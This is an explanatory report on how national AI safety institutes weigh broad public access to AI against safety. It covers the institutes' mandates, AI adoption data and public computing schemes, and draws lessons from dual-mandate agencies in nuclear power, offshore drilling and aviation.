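# How National AI Safety Institutes Balance Broad Access and Safety

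## What is a national AI safety institute, and what does broad access mean?

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, some with bodies that have a different name or structure, and an international network of them now has ten members. Most institutes cannot order a company to do anything, and most are part of governments that want people, firms and public services to adopt AI widely and soon.

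Those aims can conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose a new AI model has a specialist's knowledge of infectious disease. A clinic with no specialist on its staff could use the model to recognise an infection and choose a drug. Somebody who wanted to start an outbreak could use the same model, and would need some of the same information as the clinic. The developer could block the subject for everyone, but the clinic would then lose that help along with the attacker. The central questions about the institutes are how a government can give as many people as possible access to AI while guarding against the harm a few of them could do with it, and how much of that work one public body can do.

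### From a British taskforce to an international network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of a national AI safety institute to Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, during an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

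The American government announced its own institute in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes a plan to house it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to run tests. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models themselves.

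Japan set up an institute in February 2024, and Araujo and colleagues group it with the British and American ones as the "first wave". By that autumn, they counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies, including the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada. The similarity was sometimes loose, since Singapore had given an existing research centre a new role and the EU's AI Office was a regulator. All seven jurisdictions were rich, which the researchers considered a weakness. They thought a later wave that put more weight on innovation and AI's benefits might appeal more to developing countries.

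The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came out of the second AI summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which declared a "shared ambition" to link their institutes. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November. Its mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), lists founding members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join the launch.

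In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives two official reasons for the change, the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", a word the British institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the American one had already dropped from their names earlier that year. The membership and the interest in testing stayed the same, but British officials now presented evaluation as a source of public trust, and trust as a condition of adoption, meaning the use of AI by people, firms and public services.

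### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues found three functions in the first institutes: research, standards and cooperation.

The institutes' research is mostly practical work on testing AI systems and making them safer. The British institute, for example, has studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Work on standards turns such methods into common procedures. In most countries this work is limited to drafting guidelines; in 2024 only the United States and the EU had concrete plans to help make standards official. The institutes also make agreements with companies, universities and other governments, and try to establish what scientists agree on. For example, the British institute served as secretariat for the international report on AI risks chaired by Yoshua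 Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

From the start, some institutes did much more of the work than others. By autumn 2024, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan had said its institute would do no research and development of its own and planned to build on other countries' tests.

Evaluation is the activity that ties the functions together. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. In 2023 the British government named four subjects for its first tests:

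- abilities that could help a malicious user, for instance in hacking, biology or chemistry;
- effects on society, such as biased answers, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- the strength of the safeguards, which testers probe by trying to break them;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving an operator or making copies of itself.

The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the procedure. Evaluators first decide exactly what they want to learn and pick a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) that measures it. They settle how to run the model and score its output, so that another team can compare results. Then they work on "elicitation", repeatedly adjusting the set-up to get the best performance they can from the model on the tasks.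 They keep logs throughout and look for faults in the test itself.

Testers who fail to elicit a strong model's full abilities will report it as less dangerous than it is, and a patient attacker may later draw out more. The UK government warned at the outset that evaluations may neither find the limits of a model's abilities nor prove that its safeguards work.

Evaluators could estimate how much the infectious-disease model would help the attacker and how hard it would be for the attacker to get round the safeguards, but they would not ordinarily estimate how much the clinic gains. The British founding paper defines evaluations as assessments of "safety-relevant properties", and all four subjects on the list are kinds of harm or weakness. An institute of this design can therefore provide good evidence about risks, but somebody else has to assess the benefits and weigh the two.

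### Why most institutes cannot block a model

In Britain, the company is primarily responsible for deciding whether to release a system. The government wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. This is in some tension with the view of Araujo and colleagues that evaluations are useful because passing or failing one should lead to an action agreed beforehand. The two positions are compatible only if a developer or a regulator has agreed to act on the result.

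Araujo and colleagues give several reasons for not giving safety institutes regulatory power. A regulator of an important industry needs elaborate procedures to use its power fairly, and it attracts political fights. A small expert group without such power can move faster and hire better, in a field that changes more quickly than most areas of policy. Companies may also speak more openly to scientists than to a regulator.

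Voluntary testing makes an institute depend on companies for access. The British institute's first access to models depended on a pledge that leading companies had made to the taskforce. In April 2024 Politico reported that some of them were not honouring it, which the institute denied. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of the state helps an institute get access, because a company that refuses may face stronger enforcement later. They also report that critics fear regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch, and fear that voluntary testing could reduce support for binding rules.

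Araujo and colleagues also give an argument for the opposite arrangement, which is that the rules might be technically sounder if one agency had both the experts and the legal powers. The EU comes closest to this. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act and also has an AI safety unit and a seat in the network.

### Five things that fix a mandate

A mandate is the job a government gives a public body. The body's founding document, parent ministry, budget, legal powers and leadership determine that mandate. A government can change some of these much more easily than others.

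Most founding documents have been easy to change because few of them are laws. The British one was a policy paper, so a minister could reset the institute's purpose in February 2025 with a written statement to the UK Parliament, without a vote. The American institute supported work under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a new name and role for the institute, as MacKenzie described in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a presidential order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", after which the institute's name changed again. A statute is harder to change because only a legislature can amend it. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill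 to put the American office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

An institute's parent ministry matters because its ministers have other goals. All three first-wave institutes began under departments concerned with industry, trade or innovation. In 2023, Britain's institute took over the taskforce's research and testing, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the search for new uses of AI in public services. The same secretary of state oversaw both. In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, together with AI strategy and the drive to get the public sector using AI. A prime minister can make such changes quickly, but the Institute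 for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

Governments usually review an institute's funding every year or every few years. Britain promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding annually until the end of the decade, on condition that the institute could show it still needed that much. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024. A government can limit what an institute does by cutting its funding, without changing its mandate, because pre-release testing (testing by an outside body before the public can use a model) requires expensive computing and people whom AI companies also want to hire.

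An institute's legal powers are the hardest feature to change, because gaining them generally takes new legislation and removing statutory powers takes another vote of the legislature. Institutes without such powers rely on voluntary agreements for now. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the current American office, still describes these agreements on its page as the basis for its work with developers.

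Leadership is easier to change than any of these, because a government can replace the person who runs an institute without rewriting anything. That person has a large say in which risks the staff test first and whom the institute hires, though outsiders may find the effects of a change hard to see. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the British taskforce, stayed on as chair of the institute. By December 2025, an interim director, Adam Beaumont, was speaking for it.

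### Four kinds of access

Writers on AI policy use "access" to mean at least four different things, and improving one may not improve the others.

In its simplest sense, broad access means that people such as nurses, farmers and pupils can get useful answers from AI, in a language they speak and at a price they can afford.

Researchers and small firms also need models they can study or build on and the computing power to run them. The UK government conceded in 2023 that universities and civil society groups too often had no part in developing advanced AI. It was then building a public computing resource for AI researchers, including a supercomputer in Bristol. It promised the institute priority on that resource, so safety testing and wider access were to some extent drawing on the same machines.

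An institute's own access to models is separate from broad access, because a company can open a model fully to government testers and to nobody else. The American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

The last kind of access is the public's access to what the testers found and who decided what to do about it. This access has limits, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of how testers broke its safeguards, would help an attacker. In a 2026 paper for the network, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding the sensitive data and the testers' tricks.

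"Broad access" means that people can use AI, and that researchers and small firms can use models and computing power, wherever they are and whatever language they speak. It differs from adoption. A government can raise adoption by buying AI for its own offices or persuading large companies to use more of it, without bringing a clinic any closer to having a model it can use.

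## Who can use AI today, and what keeps others out?

In 2025, just over a third of people in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. Hardly anyone in the poorest countries did. Within rich countries, AI use varies greatly with a person's age and a firm's size.

### How many people and firms use AI

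Estimates of AI use vary partly because researchers count different things. Brookings, in *How are Americans using AI*, compared surveys that put the US figure at 33%, 39.6% and 56%. The 33% had used a chatbot at least once, while the 56% had used "AI tools" of any kind.

Surveys that use the same questions in many countries are the safest basis for comparison. In 2025, the age groups that used generative AI most and least differed by 53.6 percentage points (OECD, 2026). *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) cites a later OECD study in which 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used it, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. The gaps by education and by income were each about 21 points, while the gap between men and women was only 4.2.

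Among firms with at least ten employees, 20.2% used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier. The share was 52% for large firms and 17.4% for small ones, and the OECD expects a wide gap to remain in 2030 unless small firms get help. A separate OECD survey, summarised in entnerd's *OECD Study*, found that 61% of small and medium-sized firms used AI. The survey counted any application with AI in it, so a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot could count as an AI user. Three quarters of the users were "novices", who used simple tools for isolated tasks.

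Comparisons between rich and poor countries rest on weaker data. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures cover only one product. They also exclude people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations was wider.

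Microsoft publishes more recent estimates, but it sells AI and has an interest in the subject. Microsoft (2026) starts with usage data that its own software collects, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), the company estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones used AI in early 2026. The gap had grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1, but people in developed countries were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both periods.

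The polling company Gallup is running a survey on AI use with Microsoft. The first results cover 37 countries, with about 1,000 interviews in each between April and July 2026, according to *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (Begeek, 2026). India is not yet among them. In the median country, 43% of adults had used AI at least once, according to *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026). The share was 79% in Singapore and 3% in Malawi, where only 12% of adults had even heard of AI tools.

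Firms in some developing countries are closer to American firms in their use of AI than might be expected from these figures. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, against 43% in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. But a survey of formal firms misses many workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people and more than half work for themselves.

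### What keeps people out

Price is a smaller barrier to using AI than it was. The World Bank reports that the cost of using advanced models has fallen considerably and that many good ones are free to download. Firms still have to pay to train staff and connect AI to their existing systems, and businesses most often gave lack of information and lack of finance as their reasons for not adopting or expanding AI. A poor household may pay more for a phone and an internet connection than for the AI itself.

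About 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline. In 2024, 68% of the region's rural schools had no consistent internet access and 32% had no regular electricity. Many people who are online still don't use generative AI. In OECD countries, 87% of people aged 55 to 74 were online in 2025, six times the share who used generative AI. When asked why they did not use it, 43% of older adults said they saw no need for it, 12% cited a lack of skills, and 9% cited a lack of awareness.

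Devices also limit access, because many people in poor countries have a basic mobile phone but no smartphone. Some developers have built tools for basic phones, such as Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message, even on weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars per pupil.

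A text-message tutor is of little use to a child who cannot read, and in Sub-Saharan Africa 89% of ten-year-olds cannot understand a simple text. Adults also need to be able to judge the advice AI gives them. In a study in Kenya, an AI assistant that advised small businesses over WhatsApp helped only those that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. Equal access to the same tool can therefore widen existing gaps.

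Language affects how useful a model is even to a skilled user. Arab News (2026), covering the Microsoft estimates, reported that models' better performance in English was slowing their spread elsewhere. Developers have responded with regional models such as SEA-LION for Southeast Asia, which sometimes does better in local languages than the largest global models. Models can also be poorly suited to local conditions, which translation alone would not fix. The World Bank describes a medical tool that recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria, because its developers had trained it on data from rich countries. A clinic with little money and no specialist could understand the tool's advice and still be unable to follow it.

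Some people cannot use a given model because of where they live. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered its chatbot in mainland China, and in 2023 the Italian data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. People can get around many of these limits by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But running a large one takes computing power, which is scarce in most of the world.

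### How public computing programmes share out machines

Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. Even in rich countries, university researchers and small firms struggle to pay for the kind of computers that large AI companies use. Several governments therefore buy computers and offer free time on them, or subsidise computing time, as India does.

Britain's programme is the AI Research Resource, which has machines in Bristol and Cambridge. The government will have spent about £350 million on them by 2030, according to its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, awards most of the computing time. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes for getting it, each offering time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

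| Route | Who may apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, industry and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 GPU hours over 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority sciences, such as medical research, engineering biology and nuclear fusion | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months |

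A Gateway award equals about five chips running non-stop for three months, which is enough to test an idea. The largest Open Access award equals about 160 chips running for a year. The UK government's *AI Open Access call* set aside up to 8 million hours of chip time, enough for only five projects of the maximum size. Sovereign AI, a government programme that also invests in companies, has a separate route for a small number of start-ups it considers strategically important.

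The conditions on these awards mostly concern geography, money and the law. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* states that the work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Open Access projects have usage quotas and must comply with subsidy law. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on the start-ups and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law. None of these conditions requires an applicant to submit a model to the AI Security Institute. The institute has been promised priority on the machines, but that does not by itself give it a say in who else may use them.

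In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions propose projects, and reviewers grant them time on government computers, or models, data and cloud credits that companies have donated. The first call for proposals favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, but this preference was not a safety check on what the projects produced.

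On 8 October 2026, the White House announced a regional scheme in which 15 universities in ten southern and central states will build and share large computers for science (Gregory, 2026, *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*). The universities have already invested a combined $1 billion. The announcement gives no rules for who may apply or who will choose among applicants, and it mentions neither safety conditions nor the federal testing office.

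The European Union's AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where start-ups and small firms can also get advice and training. Firms apply for computing time through EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy such machines. Small requests get a quick check, and large ones get an expert review. A firm that trains a model there has the same duties under the AI Act as it would on private machines.

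Governments could require safety testing in return for computing time, which would give institutes without legal powers a new way to get access to models. This requirement would not reach the most capable models, because leading companies train those on many thousands of their own chips. It might make sense for a few sensitive subjects, such as engineering biology, which is one of the Open Access priorities and a field where even a small specialised model could be worth testing.

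### Does safety work raise adoption by raising trust?

Mistrust also keeps some people from using AI, and officials mention this barrier most often when they explain how a safety institute helps adoption. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer. The World Bank treats public trust as a foundation for AI and recommends independent audits and testing.

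The argument holds only if the institute's tests make AI safer, people learn that it is safer and trust it more as a result, and the extra trust leads them to use it. The surveys provide evidence only about the link between trust and use.

Within countries, trust in AI is strongly linked to use. In Gallup's American sample, 45% of daily users had high trust in the accuracy of AI's answers, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of people who used AI less often and 8% of those who had never used it. Worry varied less regularly with use, affecting 68% of daily users, 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI. Canada's figures follow the same pattern.

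These are correlations from a single round of interviews, so they don't show whether trusting AI leads people to use it more or using it leads them to trust it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs."

The official claim looks weaker when countries are compared. In the seven rich Western countries in the survey, an average of 29% of people used AI every day, compared with 17% in the other 30. Those seven also had the highest levels of worry. Wealth and good internet connections probably explain much of their heavy use, and worry has not prevented it.

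Many people use AI without trusting it much. More than half of America's daily users did not have a high level of trust in its accuracy. Use has also grown while opinion has worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, when NORC polled 1,090 people. According to Gallup, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Adoption clearly did not depend on rising trust, though it might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more.

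Mistrust seems to keep some people away. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* reports, from another Gallup survey, that nearly half of the American workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. People's stated reasons do not prove what would change their behaviour, but they show which reassurances might matter. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon would not show these workers what happens to their data, or show daily users whether the answers are accurate. Trust in accuracy is the only kind of trust that Gallup's 37-country survey measured.

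Researchers could test whether an institute's findings affect AI use by showing them to a random half of a group of people or firms, then comparing how much each half used AI over the following months. Firms might respond more than individuals. The OECD found that uncertainty about legal and data protection requirements held some firms back, and a recognised standard or an official test could reduce that uncertainty directly.

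Safety work could also support adoption by preventing a serious accident that would drive users away. Surveys of current trust cannot measure that benefit because a prevented accident does not change people's opinions of AI.

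## Can one public body both promote a technology and judge its safety?

A public body that must both promote a technology and guard against its dangers has a "dual mandate". If safety work increases adoption, the two jobs would help each other, but they can also compete for staff, money and leaders' attention. Governments have tried this arrangement with nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and later changed it in all three, usually after an accident.

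### How a reward for one task draws effort from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard economic account of the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. Paying for the measured results leads the worker to put more effort into those tasks and less into the others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, the teachers may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

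Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be best to pay a flat wage with no bonus, even when one of a worker's tasks is easy to measure. This happens when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can move effort freely between the two. They assume that people on a flat wage will still do a fair amount of work and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. They also cite studies finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where it was hard to measure what each person sold.

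A small example shows how this could affect a public body. Suppose the body chooses an amount of promotion effort, p, and an amount of safety effort, s. It receives a reward of a for each unit of promotion and b for each unit of safety. The rewards can be anything its leaders and staff value, such as a larger budget, a minister's approval or their own belief in the work. The body chooses p and s to maximise

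a·p + b·s − ½(p² + s² + 2k·p·s)

The last part is the cost of effort. Because of the squares, each extra unit of work on a task costs more than the one before. The number k measures how far the tasks compete. More work on one task makes the other harder if k is positive and easier if k is negative.

The body adds effort to each task until the next bit would cost more than it earns. At that point a = p + k·s and b = s + k·p, which gives

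p = (a − k·b) / (1 − k²) and s = (b − k·a) / (1 − k²)

With k = 0.5 and both rewards at 1, both efforts are 0.67. If the government raises the reward for promotion to 1.5, promotion effort doubles to 1.33 and safety effort halves to 0.33. If the reward for promotion reaches 2, safety effort falls to zero. Safety effort falls because the extra promotion work makes each hour of safety work harder, even though the reward for safety is the same and the staff value it as much as before.

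The result depends on how the tasks interact and on who does them:

| Arrangement | Safety effort when a = 1 | Safety effort when a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One body, tasks compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One body, tasks help each other (k = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Two bodies, neither affected by the other's work | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two bodies, each still hindered by the other's work (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

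Splitting the body protects safety work completely if the tasks were competing for the same engineers or the same director's time. Safety effort then rises from 0.67 to 1, though some of that rise comes from having two sets of staff. Splitting does nothing if the tasks themselves conflict, for instance because every reactor the promoters get built is another one for the inspectors to check. If the tasks were helping each other, a split loses that help, and safety effort falls from 2 to 1.

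The government could instead keep one body and raise the reward for safety. In the example, a safety reward of 1.25 would bring safety effort back to 0.67. But a government can only reward what it can observe. If it can measure promotion perfectly but cannot measure safety at all, it should reward promotion for less than it is worth. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for promotion is then its value to the government minus k times the value of safety.

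### Why the goal that is easier to measure tends to win

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Berkeley law professor Biber applied this reasoning to American government agencies. Biber argued that an agency will do too little towards a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture, and even if the agency's staff want exactly what the legislature wants, because legislators still have to judge the agency's performance to reward or punish it through budgets, hearings and changes to its powers.

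An agency could in principle solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber thought this would often fail, because an agency recruits people who believe in its main mission and have little interest in evidence that could hinder it. His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber and protect wild land. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reclassified protected areas so that companies could log them. Congress responded in 1964 by taking over the land agencies' power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

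A legislature cannot do that with every decision, so Biber considered several alternatives. It can split the agency, or force it to collect information about the neglected goal and hire people who understand it. It can also ask a second agency to comment on the first one's decisions, or give the second agency power to block them. He thought splitting had limited use because many goals concern the same object. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on one piece of land would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would have all the conflicting goals.

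*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* offers a different explanation for poor results, which is that staff tend to be less sure how their work relates to their agency's goals when the agency both supports and restrains the same people. According to the study, separating or ranking the goals can lead to coordination failures or the neglect of one goal, so these remedies may do as much harm as good.

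### What happened when governments separated the duties

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had an unusually clear dual mandate. A 1954 law required it to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from the hazards, in addition to its weapons work. In its official history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible."

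In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisory committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, but required the applicants to settle the safety questions before the reactor could operate. One commissioner who voted in favour explained that waiting for better evidence "might delay a very important program".

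According to the NRC history, these officials drew up detailed safety rules and acknowledged that accidents could happen. But safety was largely a matter of judgment, while everybody could see a reactor, and "the desire for tangible signs of progress was more compelling". Biber makes a very similar argument.

The AEC showed the same preference in its research budget, moving money from safety studies of existing reactor designs to the development of more advanced ones over the protests of its own safety staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core, and about 90% of the water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the test did not prove that the cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional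 committee that oversaw it, and it lost much of its credibility when they came out.

According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, and two successor agencies began work in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the other agency's development work later went to the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive for the split, since critics of nuclear power wanted a regulator with no stake in it, but President Nixon had asked for a separate agency during the oil crisis because he hoped it would license plants faster.

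Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and about half of a reactor's core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in parts of the NRC. One NRC commissioner described the agency as "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission also concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it did not put overall safety first. Inspectors concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to operators' training.

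The NRC had no duty to promote anything, but some of its work was still easier to measure than the rest. It could count licences issued and rules met, but the quality of an operator's judgment was much harder to show. The one clear gain from the split was that nobody responsible for developing nuclear power could overrule the NRC on safety. One accident cannot show whether a combined agency would have done worse.

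Japan kept promotion and safety together for longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, an electricity company disclosed that the agency had asked it to have people ask favourable questions at a public meeting in 2007. In 2012, an independent commission set up by parliament called the disaster "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. It found that the regulators and the owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant.

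Japan's parliament created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and attached it to the environment ministry. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, as they had in the American case, but the law restricted their return to ministries that promoted nuclear power. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect such a rule where good work is hard to measure, because an employer that cannot reward the right behaviour can still remove a temptation. The authority issued much stricter standards in 2013. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The reform therefore produced a regulator that was able to refuse a restart, though the Fukushima disaster had also changed what politicians and the public would accept.

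America's offshore drilling agency, the Minerals Management Service, both leased the seabed to oil companies and enforced safety rules on the rigs. It also collected the government's share of the proceeds. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, the government gave leasing, safety and revenue to three separate offices. AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)* notes that both parties had also criticised the service for failing to collect all the money it was owed, so a focus on revenue may not explain its safety failures. Revenue is easier to measure than safety, and an agency that does badly at its most measurable task probably has other problems too, which a split will not necessarily cure. Congress's auditors found in 2016 that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigation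 and enforcement.

The separation between leasing and safety lasted until July 2026, when the Interior Department merged the two bureaus again. Democrats and environmentalists saw this as a reversal of key reforms made after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the department proposed new rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic through the merged agency, and promised both "American Energy Dominance" and strong safety oversight. The proposal came too soon after the merger to show its effects. Later that month, the agency's acting head announced that he was moving to Halliburton, the oil services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving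 for Halliburton*). His departure does not show that he favoured the industry while in office, and separating the bureaus does not stop people moving between government and the companies it oversees.

The department made the offshore split itself and could undo it. Congress broke up the AEC by statute, and that separation has lasted more than fifty years.

### Changing the words without splitting the agency

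Congress chose a milder remedy for aviation. A 1958 law told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to both promote air travel and regulate its safety. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics said the FAA had let the airline cut costs at the expense of safety, and the transport secretary asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate (Lunken, *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*). That October, Congress passed an act with a section called "Elimination of dual mandate".

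The section did less than its title suggests. It made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and removed some of the language about promotion. But the negotiators from the two houses of the U.S. Congress wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only "to address any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. In December 2025, the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still required the head of the FAA to encourage both the development and the safety of civil aviation. American airline travel did become much safer over the next two decades, but airlines and regulators also adopted better equipment and shared far more information about near misses, so it would be hard to attribute the improvement to the new wording.

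The limits of the reform became obvious after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, automatic flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's approval work to Boeing's own employees, and FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

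Completely separating promotion from safety regulation might not have helped in the case of the 737 MAX. Critics of dual mandates sometimes treat the case as proof that the FAA still put the industry first, but even a regulator with no interest in selling aircraft would have needed people who understood the software, and most of them worked for Boeing. AI safety institutes have a similar problem because they rely on companies for access to models.

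### The case for keeping both goals in view

A regulator that considers only safety can also do harm. If it delays a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can identify them as easily as the people harmed by a dangerous drug it approved. Biber lists the US drug regulator among the agencies with conflicting goals because it has to make sure that drugs are safe and also get them to patients quickly. The harm from too little caution may be easier to see in this case, so promotion does not always take priority.

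Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident suggests that caution can also cause deaths. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that households used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered deaths from the accident itself. The new regulator was only partly responsible, because the reactors had begun to close before it existed and many local governments opposed restarting them. But a pure safety mandate would give a regulator no reason to count those deaths.

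A similar argument has changed the NRC's mandate. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters could point out that the NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand had also discouraged companies from applying.

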